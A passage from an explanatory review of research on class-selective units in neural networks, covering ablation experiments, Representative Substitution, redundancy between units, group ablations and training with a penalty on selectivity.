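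Human judgement produced different results again. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate a given AlexNet unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80 per cent of volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3 per cent of units in conv5 and 3.1 per cent in the next layer. Among these units, the object named matched the class with the highest index for none in conv5 and 19 per cent in the next layer.

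### The same measures across datasets and layers

Martin repeated the comparison in 78 small fully connected networks with 9,547 active units in total. Each network classified irises by four measurements of the flower, MNIST digits, or greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion). Some networks used ReLU and others used the sigmoid, a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1. A further measure, the gap, is the difference between a unit's lowest activation for a member of a class and its highest activation for a non-member. It is zero if the two groups overlap. The table gives average scores.

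| Networks or layer | Gap | Index | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Fashion | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| One hidden layer, ReLU | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Four hidden layers, ReLU | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Of these four: layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
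| Layer 2 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Layer 3 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Selectivity is higher in the last layer than in the first on every measure, so that trend seems reliable. The ranking of datasets depends on the measure. Units trained on MNIST are the most selective by the index, but those trained on Iris rank first by a wide margin on the other measures.

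Moving from sigmoid to ReLU raises the average index from 0.64 to 0.91 but informedness only from 0.77 to 0.82, probably because ReLU units are often off for most inputs, like the first unit in the example. About a fifth of all units had zero activity on more than 90 per cent of inputs. Martin considers informedness the most reliable of the four measures, although it gives every unit that separates a class perfectly the same score of 1, however narrow the gap. The gap has the opposite weakness, giving 70 per cent of units the same score of zero.

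### Class-by-class ablation on CIFAR-10

If the index is a poor measure of selectivity, a better measure might predict importance more accurately. Martin tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 76 per cent accuracy and 704 units across four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Martin divided each class's drop in accuracy by the intact network's accuracy on that class, so a fall from 60 to 45 per cent counts as a 25 per cent drop. The averages by layer are as follows.

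| Layer | Units | Index | Informedness | Drop, worst-hit class | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 7% | 1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 18% | 3% |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 6% | 0% |
| Convolutional 4 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 7% | 1% |
| Fully connected | 512 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1% | 0% |

The maximum class drop did not single out specialised units in this network. Its correlation with the overall drop was 0.89, so ablations that badly hurt one class usually hurt the others too. Ablating one unit in the second layer made the network recognise 77 per cent fewer deer and lowered overall accuracy by 15 per cent. That unit's preferred class was horse according to all three selectivity measures.

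Martin therefore added a second measure, the share of the total damage that falls on one class. The next table gives the Spearman correlations between selectivity and damage, signed so that a positive number means that ablating more selective units does more damage. For the two class-level columns, Martin used the unit's selectivity for the most damaged class. Zhou and colleagues had used its highest selectivity for any class, even if ablation damaged a different class most.

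| Selectivity measure | Overall drop | Drop, worst-hit class | Share of damage on one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Precision | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Informedness | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The figure of −0.43 for the index is almost identical to the one Morcos and colleagues found in their own CIFAR-10 network. Neither alternative measure did much better than the index at predicting damage to the worst-hit class. A unit can score high on share of damage even when its ablation changes only a handful of answers, so the third column is less promising than it looks. For 46 units, all the damage fell on one class, but in every case that class lost less than 5 per cent of its correct answers.

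For only 17 to 20 per cent of active units, depending on the selectivity measure, the class with the largest drop after ablation was the one the unit was most selective for. That class had the largest share of the damage for 28 to 31 per cent of active units. Picking one of the ten classes at random would match about 10 per cent of the time.

Martin also trained logistic regressions to predict which class ablating a unit would damage most, based on the unit's selectivity for all ten classes, and compared them with always guessing the most frequent answer.

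| Input to the classifier | Class with largest drop | Class with largest share of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 29% | 33% |
| Precision | 23% | 42% |
| Informedness | 32% | 42% |
| Always the most frequent class | 48% | 26% |

A constant guess predicted the class with the largest drop better than every classifier that used selectivity. The missing baseline in the Places experiment therefore matters, though one class in 365 is unlikely to have dominated there to the same extent.

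Finally, Martin looked for specialised units, meaning those whose ablation lost some class more than 5 per cent of its correct answers and did more than half of its damage to that class. Only 36 of the 704 units qualified. Their average selectivity index was 0.15, against 0.44 for the whole network, and Martin concluded that specialised units typically have low selectivity.

That comparison mixes layers. Most of the network's units are in the fully connected layer, where the index is high but ablation does almost no damage, so few of them can qualify as specialised. Across the convolutional layers alone, the averages calculated from Martin's tables are about 0.14 for the index, 0.30 for precision and 0.28 for informedness. The specialised units average 0.15, 0.36 and 0.32, so they are slightly more selective than units from comparable layers on all three measures. However, at most 15 of the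 36 specialised units were most selective for the class they specialised in.

### How far class-level damage explains the earlier results

The AlexNet results resolve the apparent contradiction for networks with many classes. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points on Places and 0.02 on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues found that selective feature maps in ResNet-50 mattered no more than others, but each of those maps could still be important to a few classes. However, Zhou and colleagues report the class-level correlations only for AlexNet on Places, so their results don't establish whether selectivity predicts class-level damage in ResNets.

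Averaging across classes is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, where Morcos and colleagues found their clearest negative correlation. With ten classes, a 20-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which is easy to detect. When Martin measured damage class by class on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the selectivity index rose from −0.43 to zero but did not become positive. Combining all layers in one correlation probably keeps it low, since the fully connected units have the highest index and ablating them does the least damage.

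The two networks also differ in their number of units per class. The CIFAR-10 network has about 70, while AlexNet has about 26 on Places and 10 on ImageNet. Martin suggests that a network with more units per class has less need for specialists. This is plausible but untested, because neither Martin nor Zhou and colleagues varied the number of units per class on its own. The CIFAR-10 network also used batch normalisation, which reduced class-specific damage in AlexNet.

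Knowing which class a unit prefers may help predict which inputs its ablation will affect, but is little help in predicting how much. Martin describes an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2016) on a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, trained to recall lists of words. They ablated 33 units, each selective for one letter. Recall of words without the letter was almost unaffected. The network failed on an average of 25 per cent of words with the letter, but the failure rate was at least 97 per cent for three units and zero for eight. Those three units had gaps of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.17, while removing a unit with a gap of 0.99, close to the maximum, caused no loss.

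## Selectivity and substitutability across layers and datasets

If a network can lose an almost perfectly selective unit without any loss of recall, perhaps other units can replace it. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed this to explain why Morcos and colleagues had found selective units to be unimportant. They argued that a selective unit has many potential substitutes in its own layer, while an unselective unit responds to something that few other units cover. To measure this without class labels, they based their score on images generated for each unit.

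### How Representative Substitution works

Chen and colleagues started from activation maximisation, a visualisation method from 2009 that searches for an image to which a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible:

AM(i) = the image that maximises xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i. The search starts from random noise. A forward pass through the network gives the unit's activity, and a backward pass gives the gradient, the rate at which that activity changes with each pixel. The method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activity, then repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

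The finished image often activates other units strongly too. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced independent activation maximisation, which subtracts x̄₋ᵢ, the mean activity of all the other units in the layer:

IAM(i) = the image that maximises xᵢ − x̄₋ᵢ

They then ran the image through the network and counted the units that were more active than the target. Representative Substitution (RS) is

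RS(i) = (number of units in the layer with activity above xᵢ) / (number of units in the layer)

Suppose a layer has five units, and the search for unit 1 comes down to two candidate images.

| Image | Unit 1 | Units 2 to 5 | Unit 1 minus mean of the others | RS of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 4 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Ordinary activation maximisation picks P, where two of the five units exceed the target, while the independent variant picks Q, where only one does.

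Chen and colleagues interpret an RS of 0 as a representation unique to the unit, and an RS of 1 as one that all units share. RS can't reach 1, because the denominator includes the target unit, which can't exceed its own activity. Exact copies of the target don't raise its RS, because their activity only equals the target's. In the three-unit network of the first section, u1 and u2 are duplicates, and all three units have activity 1 on a class A input. No unit's activity exceeds u1's, so u1 has an RS of 0 even though u2 carries the same information.

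### Results in four networks

Chen and colleagues compared RS with the class selectivity index in a shallow convolutional network, an MLP and two versions of the image classifier VGG16. The shallow network's convolutional layers had 64, 64, 128 and 128 feature maps, and the MLP's layers had 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units.

| Network and dataset | Relation between selectivity and RS |
|---|---|
| Shallow convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Positive in the convolutional layers, weaker with depth; in the fully connected layer before the classifier, selectivity is high and RS mostly 0 |
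| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Unselective maps have low RS in early layers; RS is small throughout the deep layers |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | RS is nearly the same for most units in every layer |
| VGG16, ImageNet | No consistent correlation in any part of the network |

The shallow network fits their account best. In its convolutional layers, the more selective a feature map was, the more units tended to exceed its activation on the image generated for it. This held for both kinds of generated image, although the independent variant gave slightly lower RS overall. The correlation weakened with depth, as did the negative relation between selectivity and importance in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Chen and colleagues suggest that a feature's uniqueness matters in early layers because those layers extract features, while later layers combine them.

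The ImageNet result broke this pattern. Chen and colleagues concluded that using a single metric to understand a network's internal representations is unreasonable. They did not test whether selectivity and RS together predict importance better than either does alone, so their argument against a single metric is based on the disagreement between the two measures.

### When a measure barely varies

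A correlation is defined only if both measures vary. If every unit in a layer has the same RS, the correlation between RS and selectivity is undefined, and if almost every unit does, it cannot be large.

Suppose that 95 of a layer's 100 units have an RS of exactly 0. The other five have distinct positive values and are also the five most selective units, in the same order. The two rankings agree as closely as the ties allow, yet the Spearman correlation is only 0.38. Replacing the ties with tiny random differences could lower the correlation further.

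Limited variation in RS undermines the comparison across layers. In the deep layers of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, RS is small for all units, so a weak correlation there doesn't establish that selectivity and replaceability have become unrelated. RS also varies too little in the fully connected layer of the shallow network to test the relation usefully. On ImageNet, many units score low on both measures, which could again hide a relation among the rest.

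Chen and colleagues took the MLP's uniform scores as a sign that the network has no layers for extracting features, and used this to explain why MLPs perform poorly. But the scores would also be uniform if RS failed to distinguish between the units of an MLP. Reporting the spread of both measures in each layer, along with the highest correlation the ties allow, would help to tell these explanations apart.

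### Problems with comparing raw activities

RS also depends on the scale of each unit's activity. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes the unit ten times as active without changing the network's outputs. The unit's selectivity index, its correlations with other units and the damage from setting it to zero also stay the same, but its RS may drop to 0 while the RS of other units rises.

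Such differences in scale are common. Li and colleagues found that average activity varied considerably between the neurons of a single network.

A constant background level of activity is a more serious problem because it affects both RS and selectivity. Suppose one unit has activity 5.5 on class A and 5 on all other inputs, so its selectivity index is 0.05. A second unit has activity 1 on class B and 0 on all other inputs, so its index is 1. If generated images stay within these ranges, the first unit is more active than the second on every image. The selective unit therefore has an RS of 0.5 and the unselective one an RS of 0. Selectivity and RS rank the two units in the same order, but neither unit can replace the other because they distinguish different classes.

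Background activity could therefore produce at least part of the positive correlation in the shallow network. Subtracting each unit's mean over a set of real images and dividing by its standard deviation would remove both problems.

RS also uses only one generated image per unit, so a second unit may exceed the target on that image but respond quite differently to photographs. Correlation and CKA compare responses over a whole dataset, which comes closer to what substitution requires, because a substitute has to supply the missing information on the images that the network classifies.

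### From replaceability to importance

Chen and colleagues inferred that selective units are unimportant because they are replaceable. They based this on their own finding that selective units have high RS and the earlier finding that selective units are unimportant. They did not ablate units to test whether those with high RS mattered less.

Correlations can't be chained in this way. Let a be the correlation between selectivity and RS, and c the correlation between selectivity and importance. The correlation between RS and importance can then be anywhere in the range

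ac ± √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

Morcos and colleagues found a c of −0.428 for their CIFAR-10 network. If a were 0.7, the correlation between RS and importance could be anywhere from −0.95 to 0.35. This range assumes that all three measures come from the same units, but the two findings come from different networks.

On this account, units in the fully connected layer should be hard to replace, and therefore important, because they are selective and have an RS near 0. Experiments on other networks suggest that such units are not important, since both Kanda and colleagues and Martin found that ablating a single fully connected unit usually did very little damage. Those units may well have substitutes, but if they do, a low RS is a poor sign that a unit has none.

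A direct test would measure selectivity, redundancy and importance on the same units. For each unit, researchers could calculate how well the rest of the layer predicts its activity on real images. They could then ablate the unit alone, its closest substitute alone, and both together. If D is the rise in loss, the redundancy account predicts that

D(i and j) > D(i) + D(j)

for a selective unit i and its close substitute j. The excess should be smaller when j is a randomly chosen unit from the same layer. And if redundancy explains the low importance of selective units, selectivity should no longer predict low importance among units that are equally redundant. Later studies have carried out parts of this test, but without including selectivity in the comparison.

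### Removing a unit and its possible substitutes

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ablated units singly and in pairs in a small MNIST network with 94.6 per cent accuracy. Its first hidden layer had 20 units. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating any of four others had little effect. Ablating some pairs together did more damage than the two separate ablations combined. For one pair, more than half of the images of a 6 were misclassified only when both units were missing.

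This fits the redundancy account, but removing two units together can also reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects when the units carry different information. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point, and two units that respond to different parts of the image each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays correct, but removing both makes it wrong. Meyes and colleagues identified such pairs by the effect of removing both units, so the result doesn't establish that the units resembled each other.

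*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested every combination of neurons from a group of six, labelled "an + vowel", in a language model. The experiment used 100 prompts and ablated the other neurons in the same six layers, except those that are always on. It measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the altered model gives the same next-word probabilities as the original.

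| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it changes almost nothing while the other five remain, so single ablation would rank it as unimportant. The group spans several layers, so a score such as RS, which detects substitutes only within a layer, would miss many of them. Not every group is redundant, however. In another group, involved in copying text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

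Researchers also use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which a joint ablation has less effect than the sum of the separate ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this for 20 pairs of related features in a model of gene activity, with a median ratio of joint effect to summed effects of 0.74. At that ratio, each of two equally strong features alone produces about 68 per cent of the joint effect, so this kind of redundancy can't explain why ablating a single unit would do no harm.

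### Similar units can still be hard to remove

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties that the redundancy account treats as one. A unit is prunable if removing it does not change the output much, and redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. They prove by construction that either property can occur without the other.

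Suppose two units always have the same activity u, and the next layer gives them weights of 5.5 and −4.5. Together they contribute u. Without the first unit the contribution becomes −4.5u, and without the second it becomes 5.5u. Ablating either unit could therefore badly disrupt the network, even though the other has identical activity. Conversely, ablating a unit with an outgoing weight of 0 changes nothing, even if no other unit in its layer has similar activity. A selective unit might therefore be unimportant because the next layer gives it little weight.

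Casper and colleagues also measured prunability and redundancy in trained networks of different widths. They estimated prunability from the share of units they could ablate at random before 20 per cent of the answers changed. They measured redundancy as the number of units in a layer minus the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the layer's variance. In AlexNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, changing the variance of the initial weights produced a trade-off between the numbers of prunable and redundant units.

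They found no consistent relation between depth and either property in the layers of ResNet18 and Inception-v3, two ImageNet classifiers. This is evidence against a general rule that substitutability falls with depth. But these are totals for whole layers, so they don't show whether the redundant units within a layer are also the prunable ones.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) come closer to comparing individual units. They trained 249 small networks on MNIST and clustered the units in each hidden layer using eight similarity measures. Four of these compare how units respond to inputs, and four compare how units affect the network's output or loss. Measures of the same type usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters based on responses had little in common with those based on effects.

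One of the effect measures is closely related to joint ablation. It uses the second derivative of the loss L with respect to the activities of two units, and for small activities

D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j) ≈ xᵢxⱼ · ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The left side is the excess damage that the redundancy account predicts. The mismatch between clusters therefore suggests that units with similar responses are often not the ones whose removals interact most strongly. This evidence is indirect because the approximation can fail when ablation greatly changes a unit's activity, and because Lange and colleagues averaged the derivative over images.

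Lange and colleagues also found that dropout made some units behave almost identically. This would explain why dropout reduced the class-specific damage in AlexNet's conv5, although the two findings come from different networks.

### Merging units and pruning by similarity

Ablation removes a unit without adjusting the weights of units that could replace it. Amjad and colleagues point out that one of two identical neurons can always replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted. Merging makes this adjustment. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges units in the same layer whose centred activities are similar, so that the remaining unit makes the contributions of both.

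If xⱼ is close to axᵢ + b, we can remove unit j and use its outgoing weights to adjust the rest of the network, adding a times these weights to those of unit i and b times these weights to the next layer's biases. For the two copies with weights 5.5 and −4.5, this leaves one unit with a weight of 1 and does not change the output. Merging therefore tests whether a substitute for the unit exists, while ablation tests whether the network works without the unit when the remaining weights are unchanged.

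Retraining after removal is a less specific test, because any recovery could come from substitutes that were already there or from new learning. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) removes one unit at random from each sufficiently similar pair in a layer, then trains the remaining weights further. Meyes and colleagues found that VGG-19 regained most of its lost accuracy after one round of retraining, even though they had removed filters at random over repeated rounds of damage.

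In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) pruned neurons by similarity in the language models BERT and XLNet. They grouped neurons by the absolute correlation of their activities over about 44,000 words and kept one random neuron from each group. This let them discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy on a range of language tasks.

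However, they trained new classifiers on the remaining activities and did not run the original models without the discarded neurons. The result therefore shows how much information the remaining neurons hold, but gives little evidence of how much damage ablation would do. Their threshold could also group neurons with an absolute correlation of only about 0.3, which are far from duplicates.

Keeping the same number of neurons at random would be a useful baseline. *DOTResize* (2025) cites earlier work that called redundancy in pretrained models "diffuse" because many random subsets of a layer's neurons can nearly match the whole layer's performance. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating the output of a language-model unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper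 similarly attributes this to training that spreads each feature over many units, and recommends ablating the feature's direction in activity space instead. If information is this widely spread, a selective unit can be dispensable even though no single unit in its layer closely resembles it.

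## Removing groups of units and training selectivity up or down

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance when researchers ablate it alone. They have tried to get around this by removing whole groups of similar units at once, and by training networks to be less or more selective than they otherwise would be.

Removing selective units from a trained network tests whether that network uses them, but not whether the task requires them, because a network trained differently might do equally well without any. A network might also need selective units while it is learning but hardly at all afterwards. To test this, researchers have to suppress selectivity at chosen stages of training.

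### Groups chosen by selectivity and activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, ablated groups of units in four networks trained on ImageNet. They used 50 target classes for AlexNet and a subset of eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given unit and target class, let a be the unit's average activity on that class and b its average on a random sample of other classes. Up to a constant factor, their two measures are

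selectivity = a − b

magnitude = a + b

Hayne and colleagues divided each layer's units into four equal parts by selectivity, then divided each part into four by magnitude, which gave 16 equal groups. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. The average fall over images of the target class is the rank deficit. Zhou and colleagues had also removed units in groups, but they chose the units by how much damage removing each one did. Hayne and colleagues formed their groups from activity alone, so the damage is a fair test of selectivity and magnitude.

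In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. The networks differed in how much damage removing the other groups did.

| Network | Target classes | Damage from the other 15 groups |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50 | Few contributed |
| VGG16 | 8 | Few contributed |
| ResNet101 | 8 | Some did considerable damage |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | Some did considerable damage, especially highly active ones |

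The size of the effect depended heavily on the class and the layer. On images of bookcases, removing the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For juncos, a kind of bird, removing a group from any layer lowered it by at most 60 places, and the most damaging group was in the last hidden layer. These figures don't convert into accuracy, because an average fall of 60 places could mean that every image fell by 60, or that a fifth of them fell by 300 and the rest stayed correct. The layers are also hard to compare because each group was a sixteenth of its layer, which is 256 units in a 4,096-unit layer and far fewer in a small one.

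Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may spread the damage over more groups, as it spread class information over more units in AlexNet. This is consistent with the results, because VGG16 showed the concentrated pattern and its standard version has no batch normalisation, while ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 do. However, Hayne and colleagues list VGG16 among the networks that use batch normalisation, which would count against their explanation.

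### Probes and ablation pick out different units

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a set of activities to find out what information they contain. Hayne and colleagues trained one on each group. The probes were most accurate for groups at both ends of the selectivity scale, those that preferred the target class and those that preferred other classes. Ablation was most damaging at only one end, mainly for the most active group.

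Part of this mismatch comes from how the two measurements work. A probe can give a negative weight to a unit that is barely active on images of bookcases, which makes the unit as useful to the probe as one that responds to bookcases. But the rank deficit is measured only on images of the target class, and setting a unit to zero changes little on images where it was already barely active. Removing the unit might lead the network to mistake other things for bookcases, which the rank deficit would not measure. A probe also learns its own weights, so it can use information that the rest of the network doesn't.

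The same problem affects similarity scores. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) used group ablations to test several of them, including CKA. Every score it tested was more sensitive to changes in what a probe could decode than to changes in the network's performance.

### Whether activity improves on selectivity alone

Hayne and colleagues conclude that an interaction between selectivity and average activity predicts damage better than selectivity does. In an interaction, the effect of one measure depends on the value of the other. Suppose that removing the most selective and most active group causes 16 places of damage, and removing any other group causes none. If we know only which selectivity strip a group belongs to, the best prediction is 4 places for every group in the top strip and 0 for the rest, which accounts for 20 per cent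 of the variance in damage. Average activity alone also accounts for 20 per cent. Together the two separate effects account for 40 per cent, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 60 per cent.

AlexNet and VGG16 came fairly close to this pattern, so combining the measures probably helps there, but how much is unknown. Hayne and colleagues read the interaction off the grids instead of fitting a predictive model, so they didn't measure the gain or test it on held-out data. Their 2,500 AlexNet images were 50 per class, all that ImageNet's validation set has for those classes, so they probably measured the activities and the damage on the same images. They could have fitted a rule on half of the 50 classes and tested it on the other half. The same group ranked highest in three more networks, which is a useful replication of that group's ranking but doesn't show how much combining the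 measures helps.

Their selectivity measure also differs from the class selectivity index in a way that matters here. In terms of their two measures,

index = (a − b) / (a + b) = selectivity / magnitude

A unit with averages of 2 and 0 and a unit with averages of 6 and 4 both have a difference of 2, but the first has an index of 1 and the second an index of 0.2. Among units with the same difference, the most active ones have the lowest index. Some of the "selective and active" units whose removal does the most damage may therefore count as unselective by the index. If so, the result is compatible with the negative correlations that Morcos and colleagues and Kanda and colleagues found.

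The unit with averages of 6 and 4 also illustrates a problem with zero ablation. Setting it to zero removes 6 on a typical image of the target class, but 4 of that is a background level also present on other images. Removing the background deletes no information about the class, but it shifts the inputs to the next layer, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. Highly active units have more background to remove, so this effect could account for some of the predictive value of magnitude. Repeating the ablations with each unit fixed at its mean would be a simple test.

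Hayne and colleagues offer two reasons why earlier studies missed the pattern. Ranking units by selectivity alone mixes a group whose removal does damage with several whose removal does almost none, so the average relation between selectivity and damage looks weak. Analyzing all layers together mixes the groups further. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), for example, maps magnitude, selectivity and ablation damage for the same neurons, but across the whole network. According to Hayne and colleagues, units in early layers are typically more active and more selective, the opposite of the trend with depth that Morcos and colleagues reported. The choice of measure is probably the reason again, since a raw difference, unlike the index, grows with overall activity.

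### What ablation leaves open

Removing groups of units only partly addresses redundancy, because substitutes in other groups or layers remain. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation also can't establish whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance.

They illustrate how to test such claims with a series of increasingly strict hypotheses. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague for any result to contradict. The prediction that such neurons exist could be proved false, but confirming it would reveal little about what they do. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strictest version predicts that ablating a neuron selective for a feature such as curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. A rival hypothesis is that networks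 rely more on directions that combine several neurons. It predicts that removing a curve-selective direction will do more damage than removing any single neuron.

The damage from removing groups of units in AlexNet was not proportional to their selectivity. It jumped for the most selective and active group, although Hayne and colleagues studied classes rather than simpler features such as curves. But a lack of proportionality is weaker evidence than Leavitt and Morcos imply, because redundancy could cause it even in a network that needs selectivity.

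### Training with a penalty on selectivity

The same two researchers had already built a more direct test. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they added a term for selectivity to the loss that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α · μ

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. μ is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Averaging within layers first keeps the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating the average. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because a classifier's outputs have to be selective for classes.

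When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity. When α is positive, training increases it, and α = 0 is ordinary training. The size of α sets how much weight selectivity gets relative to classification. At α = −1, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the selectivity term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

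They trained 20 networks for each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two datasets, has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity in ordinary training | Effect of lowering it on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% at a selectivity of 0.22; back to the ordinary level at 0.12; falls below 0.10 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No change at 2.5 times lower; about 2 points lost at 20 times lower |
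| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lost at 5 times lower; about 1 point lost at 10 times lower |

ResNet18's accuracy rose at every tested α from −0.1 to −2.5, so the gain does not depend on picking the best setting. The 2021 conference version of *Selectivity considered harmful* also reports a gain of over 1 per cent for ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet.

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network in the table, even at the smallest α tested, 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at α = 5. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce about as much selectivity as a network can have without losing accuracy.

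A network doesn't need selective units to classify these datasets well. The penalty experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore their selective units, so it doesn't contradict the group ablations. An ordinary AlexNet may depend on its selective and active units while a network trained under a penalty solves the same problem with different ones.

The effect of changing selectivity also depended on layer depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and barely changed in ResNet20. When they penalised it only in the last three, accuracy rose by less than half a point in ResNet18, and only over a narrow range of α, and fell in ResNet20. Selectivity seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones, near the output. But encouraging more selectivity in the last three layers immediately lowered accuracy in both networks.

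### What else the penalty changes

A penalty in the loss affects every weight, so it may change much more than selectivity. It may also lower the selectivity index without making the network's responses less specific to classes. Leavitt and Morcos tested several such possibilities.

Training could lower the penalty just by rotating a layer's activities, which can make units less selective without removing any information from the layer. To test for this, *Selectivity considered harmful* uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two layers by finding the combinations of units that correlate best. The result stays the same if a layer is rotated or put through any other invertible linear transformation. If the penalty had only rotated the activities, penalised networks would differ from ordinary ones no more than they differ from each other. They differed more at every penalty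 strength tested in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty.

That result rules out a pure rotation, but a network could still have kept some selective directions while changing in other ways. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that gave the highest selectivity. The highest value they found fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Near the output, these networks still had directions that were selective for classes, even though their units were not. The experiment is good evidence that a network can work without selective units, but much weaker evidence that it can work without selective directions.

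The penalty could have lowered the index just by raising units' background activity. A second selectivity measure, precision, helps to exclude this explanation. It depends only on which images activate a unit most, so adding a constant to the unit's activity doesn't change it, but the penalty lowered precision too.

When ResNet20 was trained to be more selective, many units died, meaning that they stopped responding to any image, and this alone could reduce accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the training with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of negative sums. This kept every unit from dying, but accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether units had become selective by staying silent on almost all images. At α = 0.7, accuracy in ResNet20 had already dropped by 5 per cent, while most units still responded to over 80 per cent of images.

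The penalty (or its reverse) also had side effects. In ResNet18, it lengthened training from 35 epochs (passes through the training images) to as many as 51 before the network reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy. Meta AI (2020), in a research summary, reports that networks with less selectivity coped better with blur and noise but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images. The penalty may also have a general effect unrelated to selectivity, since many extra terms in a loss improve test accuracy by keeping a network from fitting its training images too closely. Comparison with a similarly strong penalty on an unrelated property could help test this.

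These objections make it doubtful that lower selectivity itself caused the 2-point gain in ResNet18, and therefore that the usual level of selectivity is harmful. But they don't affect the finding that selective units are unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Whatever else the penalty changed, the networks trained with it had almost no class selectivity in their units and were only about 2 per cent less accurate.

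### Selective units early in training

Ordinary training produces many selective units, which is odd if networks can do without them. Omkar Ranadive, Leavitt, Morcos and others looked for the reason in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured selectivity throughout. After its first layers, the network has four groups of layers called modules, numbered 4 to 7.

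Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules within about the first fifth of the first epoch. In modules 4 to 6, it fell over the next few epochs and settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and 0.4 in module 6. In module 7, the last before the output, it stayed high, at about 0.7.

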